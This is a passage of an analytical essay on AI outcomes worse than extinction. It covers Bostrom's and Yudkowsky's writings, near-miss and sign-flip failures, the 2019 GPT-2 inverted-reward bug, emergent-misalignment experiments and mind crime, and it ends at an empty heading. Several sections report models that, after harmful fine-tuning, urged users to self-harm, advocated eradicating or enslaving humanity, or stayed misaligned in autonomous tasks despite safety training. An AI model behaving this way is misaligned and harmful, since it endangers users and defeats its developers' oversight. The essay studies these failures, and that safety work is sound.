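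Some readers read suffering into Bostrom's definition. In a guide to his classes for the website ClearerThinking, Moore (2016) compares this shriek to Ellison's story and describes humanity as "immiserated by the perpetual rule of a supercomputer". A shriek could take that form, but the definition depends on how far a future falls short of the best one, not on whether its overall value is negative. It would equally fit a world of mildly contented people who had missed almost everything worth having.

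Bostrom did recognise that a future could have negative value. He imagined an upload that makes itself superhumanly intelligent, takes control, and perhaps prevents anyone else from uploading. The resulting world might reflect one egoist's preferences, and in the worst case it "would be worse than worthless". The argument from indifference offers no reassurance here, because an upload keeps the values of the human it was copied from, which could include cruelty, vanity and resentment that an AI designed from scratch would have no reason to possess.

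Bostrom touched on the same ranking when he discussed voluntary extinction. He wrote that if it really were better not to exist, humanity's decision to die out would not count as an existential disaster. His definition of a bang therefore assumes that existing is no worse than not existing. He stated this assumption openly, but his classification has no separate category for futures in which it is false. His 2002 chart had only two degrees of intensity, "endurable" and "terminal", with nothing ranked as worse than terminal. The terminal degree grouped death with severe permanent brain damage, a lifetime prison sentence and permanent enslavement.

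*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, has since objected that Bostrom set the bar for existential risk too high, because mass suffering that does not end in extinction fails to qualify. This is a fair objection when the suffering is temporary. Bostrom wrote that a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years would be extremely horrible but still endurable, since humanity could recover. The objection is less fair when the suffering is permanent, because a repressive world regime that never ended would fall under "shrieks", one of his categories of existential risk.

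The opposite complaint is that "existential risk" is too broad. It covers both an empty universe and one full of misery, although someone who cares about suffering may think the second far worse and want different precautions against it. Work to reduce existential risk as a whole could even make the misery more likely, by preventing extinctions that would have left nobody to suffer. Sotala and Gloor later treated suffering risks separately.

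Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, but he gave no separate figure for futures worse than extinction. He warned that people tend to overrate scenarios that make good stories, because films and novels make those scenarios feel familiar. People may therefore underrate the sudden and complete disappearance of humanity, which would make a dull film. Bostrom did not apply the warning to a machine that torments its makers, but that would make a much better film, so the warning clearly counts against trusting a feeling that the scenario is realistic.

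### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky changed his position in stages. In 2004 he said he made his first mistake at sixteen, when he thought a powerful enough self-improving machine could safely be left to work out morality by itself. He did not admit this was a problem until he was twenty. Even after he accepted Friendly AI as a consideration, he did not immediately slow down.

In a September 2008 blog post, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky recalled that when he was younger he had believed the Singularity was invulnerable. He thought nanotechnology might wipe out humanity first, but that if people survived long enough, a superintelligence would arrive and be too clever to go wrong. Even after he began writing about Friendly AI, he did not feel that failure could really happen. He compared himself to a teenager who knows that car crashes kill people but still does not wear a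 seat belt.

In late 2002 he asked what his 1997 AI proposals would have done if anyone had carried them out, and concluded that they would have killed him and everyone else. He had argued that the risk of going ahead without full knowledge was worth taking, and he now saw that a clever argument for taking a risk gives no protection against it. He decided to stop and admit that he was not ready to write the code. He lost standing among other researchers as a result, because they expected anyone with ambitions in the field to have a program under way or a company raising money for one.

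The disaster that changed his mind was death, which he describes as an "Oops" followed by "the thud of six billion bodies falling". In his dispute with den Otter he had counted every failure as zero, and the post gives no sign that he had moved the figure below zero. He now thought failure was more likely, and it felt real to him. Introducing a collection of emails from November 2004 about his younger brother's death to readers outside transhumanism, Yudkowsky (2004) called death "a great evil" that he would oppose whenever he could. Given those values, the risk of death was enough to convince him that nobody should build an AI without understanding it, even without the risk of a fate worse than death.

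A commenter on the 2008 post noticed that the count might be incomplete. While discussing whether a very small risk from AI could matter less than the risk of an asteroid impact, he made an exception in parentheses for "the creation of hell-worlds with negative utility". An asteroid can at most reduce the value of the future to about zero, so if an AI could make it negative, AI would be the greater risk even if the two disasters were equally likely.

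### What coherent extrapolated volition was for

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a goal for a Friendly AI. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but Yudkowsky calls box B his volition because he would choose it if he knew the facts. A CEV machine would make the same kind of correction for all of humanity. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had become more like the people they wished to be, and had developed together. It would then act where the resulting wishes agreed.

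Yudkowsky used three rough measures to describe how extrapolating people's wishes could go wrong. "Spread" is the unpredictability of what a person would come to want. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone would complain both at getting a banana and at not getting one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He also wanted vetoes to be easier than commands, so that a distant future self could readily say "stop" but would need much more agreement to make something happen. By the time he finished writing, he had come to regard these rules as optional, because they might make the first design too hard to replace.

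Replacing the first design was central to Yudkowsky's plan. He proposed CEV as an "initial dynamic" rather than a permanent government. It would work out what humanity wanted and could then rewrite itself or shut down. He complained that nobody else who proposed moral rules for AI had allowed for the rules being wrong. Humankind, he wrote, should not spend eternity wishing the programmers had done something differently. People would have to survive the mistake to regret it, so he was worried about something other than extinction.

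Yudkowsky explained how the mistake could arise by supposing that human psychology contains hundreds of separate drives, labelled U₁ to U₂₄₅. A designer who writes ten commandments might capture rough versions of the first ten. The AI would then completely disregard the other 235, and might protect people from harm by taking away their liberty, as the robots do in Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands". He thought that humanity would be "screaming" at such an outcome.

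He nevertheless considered it unlikely. Most people careless enough to choose foolish goals, he argued, would also be too careless to get the engineering right. They would not trap anyone in a world like those of Williamson's story or *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*: "Mostly, they're just gonna kill ya." This is the clearest dismissal of the worry in his writing of the period, and it assumes that technical skill and moral caution go together. That may well be true while each team has to solve everything for itself. But if one team published a reliable method for giving an AI whatever goal its makers chose, another team could use it without having the caution that was needed to develop it.

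### Everlasting hell for somebody else

The essay's most explicit account of torment involves a CEV that works as designed. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if only 20% of people were kind, even after the machine had extrapolated what they would want. Ordinary selfishness would stop the other 80% from voting themselves into "everlasting hell". But they might adopt a rule that anyone with computing power could use it as they pleased, including to create and torture innocent minds. None of the six billion existing voters would lose anything under this rule, unless they cared about fairness. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility".

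The argument from indifference does not apply to this example because the wish for suffering comes from people, not from the AI. The AI serves a population in which some people are cruel and many others do not mind. The victims would be in a condition worse than death, but the voters might have excellent lives. Whether such a future would be worse than extinction would depend on how many minds the torturers created and how badly they treated them.

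The essay includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and a contributor named Christian Rovner, who was uncomfortable that the design did not rule out a majority oppressing a minority. Yudkowsky conceded that a CEV could in theory do "arbitrarily awful things" if the extrapolation failed to bring out the better side of human nature. He still refused to write a bill of rights into the first version. If he wrote down ten rights, he expected to get at least three wrong, and he thought imposing them on everyone would amount to taking over the world.

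Yudkowsky's main protection was a "Last Judge", a person the programmers would choose for tolerance and broad-mindedness. The judge would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could also switch the machine off at any point before its final release, but they could not steer it. After a refusal, they might try another definition of what humanity wants, though he suggested a limit of about three attempts.

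A judge who saw a world full of tortured minds would presumably reject it, but Yudkowsky admitted that other cases would be harder. An American from 1800 who saw the country in 2000 would be horrified by much of it, including some of the improvements, and Yudkowsky was sure that any good future would contain something to horrify people today. The judge would have to distinguish moral progress from moral catastrophe while being shocked by both. A catastrophe might also be hard to see if its victims were software on somebody's private computer.

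Yudkowsky was not entirely consistent about whether extinction was the worst outcome. Several times he excused a possible flaw in CEV by saying that it would be better than being dead. In his reply to Rovner, however, he guessed that humanity would eventually adopt a bill of rights that bound its descendants forever and ruled out "deadly darknesses", because we would "sooner destroy ourselves" than let such things happen. He was ranking some futures below extinction, and he expected most of humanity to agree. He made the point in a single sentence while answering readers' questions, and he did not estimate how likely those futures were.

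### Ten dollars for 48 hours

Yudkowsky did not want people to spend much time on such questions. In the same essay he announced that anyone who wanted to argue on the SL4 mailing list about what a CEV would decide, or what kind of world it would create, would first have to donate to the Singularity Institute. The price was $10 for 48 hours, $50 for a month, $200 for a year, or $1,000 for the right to continue until the Singularity. Members could still point out problems for free, but he warned that he would bill anyone who disguised speculation by adding that it "could be a problem".

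His reason for the rule was that arguing about the good society is fun while the technical work is hard, and that without the technical work everyone would die whatever they had decided. The rule follows from his view that extinction was the likely result of failure. It also gave a member who feared that a CEV would permit something monstrous a reason to keep quiet, or to restate the fear as a narrow point about design. Few posts on the subject would therefore be weak evidence that few members of the list had thought about it.

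Technical discussion was exempt, and it sometimes led to failures in which people survive. On 12 June 2004, in *Collective Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) answered Michael Roy Ames, who had described humanity's volition as data that the AI would use to find out what people want. Yudkowsky objected that an AI built to satisfy human desires as fully as possible could alter people to make their desires easier to satisfy. He wanted the machine to work out what humanity would decide, and to treat its own decisions as an approximation to that. The altered people would be alive and satisfied, and although their lives might be empty by present standards, nothing in the example suggests that they would have reason to prefer not existing.

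### The dispute over smiley faces

The smiley faces became the standard picture of a failed AI partly through an argument between Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In 2001 Hibbard proposed building superintelligent machines that would recognise and value expressions of human happiness. In a draft chapter on AI and global risk that he circulated in 2006, Yudkowsky quoted the proposal and asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard objected, and they argued about it on SL4 and several other mailing lists that June.

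Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, explained that many AI researchers had made similar mistakes, and that he had singled out Hibbard because Hibbard had published his. He thought the problem applied generally to supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, and to reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards. A set of photographs can teach a system to tell smiles from frowns, but many rules will fit the same photographs, and some of them also count a drawing of a smile or a pattern of molecules as a smile. The difference may not show during training, but it matters once the machine is powerful enough to manufacture whatever satisfies its rule most easily.

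Hibbard did not accept that this was a general result. In *Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) argued to another SL4 member, Robin Lee Powell, that anyone who believed reinforcement learning could produce intelligence but must fail to produce friendliness needed a scenario that demonstrated it. A week later, Hibbard (2006) told Yudkowsky that he was "not demonstrating a general problem". Yudkowsky had complained that his opponent could always appeal to a different algorithm without specifying how it would avoid the defect.

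Hibbard was right that one badly trained recogniser does not prove the whole method unworkable. It would be odd to assume that engineers could build a machine able to rearrange a galaxy but could not teach it to tell a person from a cartoon. But the machine could know that a molecular smiley face is not a happy human being and still keep making them, if an earlier, cruder recogniser had already fixed what it valued. Hibbard's proposal therefore depends on whether the machine's goal improves along with its intelligence, and the exchange did not settle that.

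The smiley faces are a mild worst case for anyone who is not killed to make room for them. A molecular face has no mind, so a galaxy full of them contains no happiness or pain, and its value in the simple sum is zero. This outcome depends on the machine having a poor smile recogniser. A better one that accepted only the expressions of living people would give the machine a reason to keep people alive and control their faces, but would not guarantee that they were happy.

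## Why might an almost correct AI be worse than a completely wrong one?

A machine that counts only the smiles of living people is closer to what its designers wanted than one that makes molecular smiley faces, but people may fare worse under it. The near-miss argument generalises from cases like this. An AI that is indifferent to humans uses their atoms for something else, which leaves nobody to suffer, whereas one that has learned most of what humans care about has a reason to keep them in existence, but under conditions that disregard whatever it failed to learn.

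Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes about preventing suffering, argues on his website, Reducing Suffering, that as designers move an AI's goals away from paperclips and towards human values, they also raise the chance of missing those values by a little. An AI that did so might create large numbers of creatures enough like us to have our sympathy. Tomasik calls this a "near miss", although safety engineers use that term for an accident that almost happened and hurt nobody.

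### A machine that values survival and activity

Suppose an AI scores each year of a person's life by adding two marks between 0 and 1, one for survival and one for activity. Its designers forgot to include the wish not to suffer and the freedom to leave, which here includes the freedom to die. The figures in this table are invented, and the last column uses the scale on which 0 is neither better nor worse than not existing.

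| What the AI does with people | Survival | Activity | AI's score | Welfare per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lets them live as they choose | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | +0.5 |
| Kills them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps them alive and busy by force | 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.5 |

The AI chooses the last row, which is the worst for the people in it. A paperclip maker gives no marks for survival or activity, so it would kill them, while an AI with all human values would let them live as they choose. Getting half of the values right is therefore worse than getting none right.

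A condition worse than death becomes permanent only if the AI both disregards suffering and prevents people from leaving. If it placed no value on freedom but penalized suffering, it would have a reason to keep its captives comfortable, and a comfortable captivity may still be better than death. If it ignored suffering but let people leave, anyone whose life became unbearable could end it.

The example also depends on two assumptions. The first is that misery raises the AI's score. If contented people were more active than exhausted ones, the same AI would keep them content. The second is that the AI counts only beings that feel as people. An AI with a cruder concept of a person could get a perfect score from moving bodies without minds, and the result would be as empty of feeling as a galaxy of smiley faces.

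A design can come close to its target without causing any misery. In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined a programmer who tries to give an AI the principle "Do what I want" and gets close enough that the AI does not simply make paperclips. The AI scores +20 when 20 units of something the programmer weakly wants exist, and +60 when 30 units of something the programmer strongly wants exist. If what the programmer weakly wants is hard to obtain, the AI does better by altering the programmer to crave something plentiful, such as iron atoms, and supplying that instead. Yudkowsky counted this as destroying the world, but the programmer might be satisfied. One reader commented that he would not mind being "blissed out by iron atoms".

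Yudkowsky concluded that flawed designs of this kind cannot be repaired, because a superintelligence would look for a way around every rule against altering people. Another reader replied that designers could easily fix the problem by defining what people want as what they wanted before the AI started running. That would remove the AI's incentive to alter people, but it would not help if the designers had recorded a wish wrongly, which is the usual problem in a near miss.

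### The plain, the peak and the pit

Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, described the argument as a landscape where height represents the value of the future each possible AI would produce. Most of it is a big flat plain, where AIs simply kill everyone. Friendly AI is a tall, sharp peak surrounded by "a pit that's astronomically deeper", which contains many almost-Friendly AIs and other designs that sound natural to humans. He said he would prefer the plain if an attempt to reach the peak was more likely to end in the pit.

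The worked example gives some support to the claim about where the pit is. To support the claim about how deep it is, Slepnev argued that pain is easier to produce than the things humans value. Pain is a state inside a mind, while much of what people want, such as real friends and real achievements, also depends on the world outside it, and so should take more matter and energy to provide.

Other LessWrong members were not convinced. One objected that something can be harder to achieve without having a lower maximum, since the additional ingredients of a good life might be complicated to specify but require very little mass or energy. Another saw no basic asymmetry. Pleasure and pain, this member argued, are probably the most efficient ways to create value and disvalue in a computer, so anyone who simply adds them up would find the best outcome about as good as the worst is bad. Slepnev himself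 said he was not sure the argument was true.

A supporter offered a different reason for pessimism. A very good future needs many things at once, including freedom from pain, boredom, loneliness and injustice, whereas one serious fault can ruin it. If a good future had ten necessary features and an AI had an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, it would get all ten right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). This makes it plausible that a small error would lose much of a future's value, but it does not show that the result would be worse than nothing. The other 65% of attempts would each contain at least one fault, but a fault such as the loss of all novelty might only make the future dull.

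Tomasik gives a milder example of a near miss, which he calls MisconfiguredMinds. People ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures, but it slightly misinterprets "happy". The brains it creates are a bit abnormal and suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Because the AI does not intend their suffering, each mind suffers much less than it would in a world designed for torment, but there might be an astronomical number of minds.

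He also draws a curve of near-miss risk against the amount of research into giving AIs human values. The risk is close to zero if nobody does any research, because then no AI comes close to having human values, and it is zero if the research succeeds perfectly. It peaks somewhere in between. He does not say which side of the peak humanity is on now.

Tomasik doubts that near misses are the worst case overall, though he says he has no firm opinion. An AI that had absorbed most human values might know enough to prevent the most extreme agony even while it created billions of depressed minds, whereas an indifferent AI would not hold back if minds in pain were useful to it. An AI that misunderstood sentience might also create far fewer feeling creatures than a successful Friendly AI would. He still worries about near misses mainly because, in a small group of them, the AI aims directly at what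 people most want to avoid.

### One reversed sign

The simplest of these is the sign flip. In July 2010, in a satirical LessWrong thread for far-fetched torture scenarios, a commenter imagined that the Singularity Institute had built a Friendly AI. Just as the AI finishes working out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a cosmic ray flips the sign bit in its utility function, which assigns each outcome a number that the AI tries to maximize. The AI then carries out "the anti-CEV of humanity for the lifetime of the universe". Yudkowsky replied that he used the sign bit as a standard example of how not to design an AI.

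Let V be a function that scores futures exactly as humanity would on reflection, with +100 for a flourishing future, 0 for an empty one and −100 for universal torment. An AI that maximises V chooses the flourishing future. If the sign is reversed, the AI maximises −V, which gives torment the highest score, so it chooses torment. The more accurately V describes what people value, the worse the result. An AI designed to maximise paperclips would, with its sign reversed, only minimise the number of paperclips.

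Tomasik points out that the damage depends on how much worse things could get than they would in the ordinary course of events. There will never be many paperclips compared with the number a superintelligence could make, so an AI that minimised them would remove very few. With suffering, the potential damage is much larger. If the future would otherwise contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible, an AI built to prevent suffering could remove only that millionth, while the same AI with its goal reversed could add nearly all the rest.

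Cosmic rays are the least serious cause, since engineers already build memory that detects and corrects flipped bits. People also make sign errors. Tomasik gives an example from the 2016 American presidential election, when an aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign, asked the IT staff about a suspicious email. One of them replied that it was "a legitimate email" when he had meant to type "illegitimate", and the hackers got into Podesta's account. His reply was only two letters off, but it did harm that neither a correct reply nor gibberish would have done.

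### Keeping the first machine away from hell

Yudkowsky later turned his remark about the sign bit into a design rule. He uses the term "hyperexistential risk" for an outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that designers should keep an AI far, in the space of possible designs, from any AI that would cause such an outcome.

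1. An AI that contains a full representation of V is very close to one that maximises −V, since a single error can turn one into the other.
2. The designers of a first AI cannot be certain that they have excluded every such error.
3. The AI would also be a target for extortion. Anyone who wanted something from it would know that the most effective threat was to bring about the minimum of V.
4. An AI that lacks the information needed to identify futures worse than death cannot be turned towards them by reversing a sign.
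5. The first powerful AI should therefore not contain V, and above all it should not contain the parts of V that describe what people dislike more than death.

He first considers an easier precaution, which is to keep V but add a decoy term, W, so that the AI's utility function becomes U = V + W. W treats some harmless object, such as a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it, as the worst thing in existence. Suppose a unit of matter used for torment scores −100 under V, and the same matter used for that paper scores −1,000 under W. An AI with U reversed gets +100 per unit from torment and +1,000 from paper, so it fills the universe with paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips.

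Yudkowsky rejects this version because a capable AI would remove the decoy. It would notice that nobody would make the paper unless W penalised it, so it could prevent the "worst thing" by leaving W out of its successor. He suggests that W could instead penalise some unimportant event that would happen at least once anyway. A LessWrong reader objected that an error might reverse V but not W. The AI would then maximise −V + W, under which torment still scores +100 and paper scores −1,000, so the decoy would do nothing.

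Another proposal on LessWrong has the AI maximise XU, where U runs from 0 to 1 and X is a trivial switch that the AI can set to 1 or −1. Normally it sets X to 1 and makes U as high as it can. If an error changes the goal to −XU, it sets X to −1 and still makes U as high as it can. This protects against a reversal of the whole function, but not against an error inside U that reverses only the part that determines whether pain counts as bad.

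Yudkowsky's preferred solution is a "Task AGI", a general AI that does a limited job and avoids affecting anything its operators have not approved. It would avoid harm by avoiding side effects in general, so it would not need a description of the worst ones. He accepts that a powerful Task AGI would still be close to a design that kills everyone, because most simple goals imply killing people and anything strong enough to save the world could destroy it if its limits failed. A design that causes torment is easier to avoid because it has to pick out one narrow set of outcomes.

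The rule has drawbacks because an AI without V cannot be the final guardian of human interests. The rule also excludes goals such as coherent extrapolated volition from a first machine. Yudkowsky says such a machine should not try to infer human values in general, but he allows that it might learn from examples labelled by people if the labellers gave death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad".

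That allowance led to an objection from a reader of *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, the copy of the article on Arbital, a website for explaining mathematics and AI. The reader observed that an AI trained in this way would be indifferent between killing everyone and tormenting everyone, so it would have no reason to choose the better outcome if forced to pick one. It would also refuse to help a severely ill person who begged to die. This is a real loss, though the reader conceded that its size depends on how often such choices arise.

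A second reader asked how anyone could learn what people value without also learning what they hate. To find out whether someone values being free of pain, for example, one has to compare it with being in pain. This suggests that any AI able to learn human preferences from examples will learn which outcomes people consider worst as well as which they consider best.

Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the Singularity Institute's later name) reached a similar recommendation through a more general argument. They argue that programming mistakes are more dangerous when an AI's behaviour depends on detailed knowledge of people. If a bug makes an AI pursue some objective without limit, it is better for the objective to be about solving puzzles than about human preferences, especially if the bug has reversed the objective's sign. They suggest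 that the very worst outcomes depend on information an AI can get only from a model of humans.

They acknowledge that it is difficult to build useful AI without models of humans. Human preferences are the obvious source of information about which tasks are useful and what counts as doing them well. Even a task that seems unrelated to preferences, such as designing a city's transport system, reveals something about the people who will use it. An AI that models people may also perform better. They thought that an AI trained in a virtual environment would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. Developers have since trained their leading systems on enormous quantities of human text, so this precaution is now largely impractical for systems of that kind.

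### The language model with an inverted reward

A sign flip has happened to a language model. In 2019 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI were fine-tuning GPT-2, which means giving an already trained model further training for a particular purpose. People compared samples of its writing, and the researchers rewarded the model for text that people preferred. They also penalised it for drifting too far from the ordinary language it had learned before, because without that penalty a model can get a high reward for nonsense.

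If r is the reward, k measures the drift and b is the weight given to it, the model should maximise r − bk. Reversing the whole expression gives −r + bk, which rewards both bad text and drift and would usually produce gibberish. But the same coding error also flipped the sign of the drift penalty, according to OpenAI's account, which LessWrong user Anirandis quoted in *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*. The two reversals of the penalty presumably cancelled out, leaving −r − bk, so the model learned to write fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible. The instructions told people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep while it trained and found out only when it had finished.

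Anirandis asked whether sign flips could still be called extremely unlikely after the GPT-2 case, and several people said yes. One replied that a reversed goal produces the worst possible future only if everything else about the AI is nearly perfect. The AI must have a correct description of human values and be very good at acting on it, or it will just use people as raw material. GPT-2 was nowhere near that standard, and the obscene text it produced was far from the worst possible outcome.

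Another commenter argued that developers would notice a reversed reward. An AI trained from scratch with one would probably not learn at all, which had happened many times when the commenter made the same mistake. The commenter put the chance that such an AI would kill everyone before anyone noticed at under one in a million. They found the failure more plausible if developers inserted a goal into an AI that already knew a great deal about the world, but seriously doubted that developers would do this.

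The OpenAI incident fits the second description better than the first. GPT-2 had already learned to write when the researchers gave it a new objective, and that skill made the reversed objective effective. Developers still train language models on text first and shape their behaviour afterwards. But the 2019 failure was harmless, and obvious to anyone who read a page of output. It shows that a sign error can get past competent programmers and produce the opposite of what they wanted, though this system had no power to resist being switched off.

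### Emergent misalignment

More recent experiments have produced something like a reversal without any error in the training code. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure computer code without warning the user. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that when the model was then asked questions unrelated to programming, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated the eradication of humanity. About 20% of its answers to selected questions were misaligned, and in some it said that AI should enslave humans.

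Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. In a control experiment, they fine-tuned the model on the same insecure code but presented it as material for a security course, and most of the effect disappeared. This suggests that the model responded to what the examples implied about the character of the assistant who wrote them, rather than to the code itself.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for that character by comparing the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They found several patterns that corresponded to misaligned personas, and one "toxic persona" controlled the bad behaviour most strongly. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

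*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides evidence that this persona existed before the harmful fine-tuning. Its experiments identified a small set of directions in the internal activity of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an Alibaba model already trained to be a helpful assistant, before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing those directions during fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model without the harmful fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

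That is the closest thing in a real system to the danger Yudkowsky described. A model trained to be helpful contained a usable representation of a harmful assistant, and modest interventions were enough to turn it into one. The similarity is limited, because V is a precise score for every possible future and these directions represent something much vaguer, perhaps the stock villain in the model's training text.

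Restoring alignment can be harder than the OpenAI result suggests. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0.0% to 40.7%. Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty as it wrote fully restored its honesty, but between 20.8% and 24.2% of its answers were still misaligned.

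The effect also varies a great deal from one model to another. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight openly available models on thirteen harmful datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, including anti-human sentiment. They measured each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

change = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that misbehaved 10% of the time before fine-tuning and 55% afterwards would score 0.45/0.9 = 0.5. On anti-human sentiment, Ministral-3-14B had the highest average across the thirteen datasets, at 0.46, followed by Llama-3.3-70B at 0.35. Four other models scored between 0.23 and 0.26, Gemma-4-31B scored 0.07, and Qwen3.8-27B did not change. Models fine-tuned on harmless answers to the same prompts also hardly changed, so the harmful content caused the effect.

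Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, so part of its score may reflect a damaged model. Qwen3.8-27B may have escaped misalignment because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture untouched. The figures are also less certain because other language models judged the answers and each model had only one training run per dataset. Fine-tuning on the insecure code that started this research produced no misaligned answers from these eight models on Betley's eight original questions, but it did make them more discriminatory on the larger test. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment is broad but uneven, and that a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning helps predict how badly it will answer afterwards.

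A harmful answer is also weak evidence that a model has a goal. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one model on six kinds of harmful data. Some versions behaved badly and described themselves as misaligned, while others produced harmful answers but identified as aligned AI systems. A superintelligence would need a far more stable aim than these versions showed to keep people in misery for thousands of years.

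The models' answers also don't clearly recommend an outcome worse than death. Eradicating humans would mean extinction, which is no worse than death. Enslaving them is closer to what Vinge feared and might be worse, but a sentence recommending it is not a plan for carrying it out. The experiments show that an AI trained on human language and then taught to behave well can still easily be made to behave badly. They provide little evidence about what such an AI would do if nobody could stop it, and none about how much anyone would suffer.

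### How much has to go right first

One objection to the strict sign flip is that it requires too much success. Somebody must first describe human values fully, build an AI that pursues them reliably, and then miss an elementary mistake. A team capable of the first two would probably have several groups specify the goal independently and compare the results, which is one of the checks Tomasik suggests. The 2019 bug got through in a small research project where an error had little consequence.

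The AI in the worked example needs much less, because its designers only have to make it care about living people and forget two things that matter to them. In 2004 Yudkowsky thought that anyone careless enough to choose a foolish goal would also get the engineering wrong and simply kill everyone. Language models weaken that argument somewhat, because they learn a great deal about people from text before anyone tries to give them a goal, and careless developers get this knowledge as easily as careful ones. But an AI could understand perfectly what people value and still care only about paperclips.

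The objection that developers would notice also looks weaker than it did in 2020. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes experiments in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found emergent misalignment under realistic training conditions. Standard safety training made their model behave well in conversation, but the misalignment persisted when the model carried out tasks on its own. Developers who tested the model only in conversation would have thought they had fixed the problem. The researchers did remedy it by breaking the association between cheating on a task and being bad in general.

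Less precise failures are easier to reach but tend to be less terrible. The worst outcome requires an AI that can identify exactly what people find unbearable and aims to cause it. An AI that overlooks suffering will cause it only where it is useful, as in the table, or by accident, as in MisconfiguredMinds. The harm may therefore be less severe across a wide range of designs far from the correct one, and extreme only in a narrow range close to it.

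Even the shallow part requires five conditions to hold together. The AI's goal must refer to people who can feel, leave out their suffering, and deny them a way out. Their misery must also improve the AI's score, and the error must go uncorrected until it is too late. If each condition had a probability of one half, given those before it, the probability of all five would be 1/32, or about 3%. If each had a probability of one tenth, it would be 1 in 100,000. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities for a superintelligence, and the experiments on language models bear mainly on the first and last conditions.

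## Could vast suffering come from an AI that does not aim at it?

In near misses and sign flips, the AI's own goals refer to people, but suffering might also come from an AI that takes no interest in what anyone feels. It might create suffering minds as part of its own thinking, or run them as workers. It might obey a cruel person, or try to win a dispute by threatening to cause suffering.

Sotala and Gloor sort the suffering a superintelligence might cause into three categories: flawed realisation (close to what Tomasik calls a near miss), mind crime, and suffering subroutines. They treat overwork and human cruelty separately, as things a well-designed superintelligence could prevent. For them, an "astronomical suffering outcome" requires only that a fraction of the population suffers more than everyone in Earth's history put together. They cite an estimate that a single star could support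 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of those were in agony, that would be 10¹⁶ minds, roughly 100,000 times the number of humans who have ever lived. The others might be happy, so such a future need not be worse than extinction.

### Simulated people

"Mind crime" is Bostrom's term, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, for the harm an AI does to conscious beings inside its own computations. An AI could do this harm while only seeking information. *Superintelligence 12*, a guide to part of the book for an online reading group, gives the example of an AI that simulates humans to learn about their psychology and then quickly destroys them. An AI might also simulate the history of life on Earth to estimate how often intelligence evolves, and so whether it should expect to meet other civilisations. Sotala and Gloor point out that this could repeat the suffering of wild animals throughout that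 history.

Yudkowsky had described the problem years earlier, in a December 2008 blog post called *Nonperson Predicates*. An AI that deals with people will look for models that predict what they do and explain why they talk about having experiences. The most accurate model of a person may be a simulation so detailed that it is a person too. An AI that tests many hypotheses might create trillions of such people, "who die when they are disproven". Yudkowsky was mainly worried about killing them. A simulated person who exists for a second and feels nothing unpleasant has not suffered a fate worse than death, but an AI that simulated prisoners to predict how they respond to torture might create people who do suffer one.

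As a safeguard, Yudkowsky wanted a test that gives 1 for every program that is a person and either 0 or 1 for every other program. A result of 0 would prove that a program is not a person, but a result of 1 would be inconclusive. A test that always gave 1 would never class a person as a nonperson, but it would also forbid every model. He admitted he had no useful test. One reader asked why the designers had to solve this themselves when a Friendly AI could do it for them. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would have to work out what consciousness is without simulating anything conscious in the process.

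The main reply is that a competent AI would not need to simulate whole people. It could work with probabilities covering many possible people, much as a weather forecaster predicts rain without tracking each water molecule. Yudkowsky thought that would be convenient but asked how anyone could know it was true. Even the abstract parts of a model interact with one another, and those interactions might be enough to create a mind.

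A member of the reading group argued that mind crime would be tolerable if it stopped once the AI had matured enough to see that it was wrong, because the benefits of a Friendly AI would far outweigh it. This argument assumes that the AI's values would cover simulated people. Sotala and Gloor warn that an AI programmed to care only about humans might be indifferent to all other minds, including those it creates. Humans could then live well without learning how the minds inside the machine were treated.

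### Suffering subroutines

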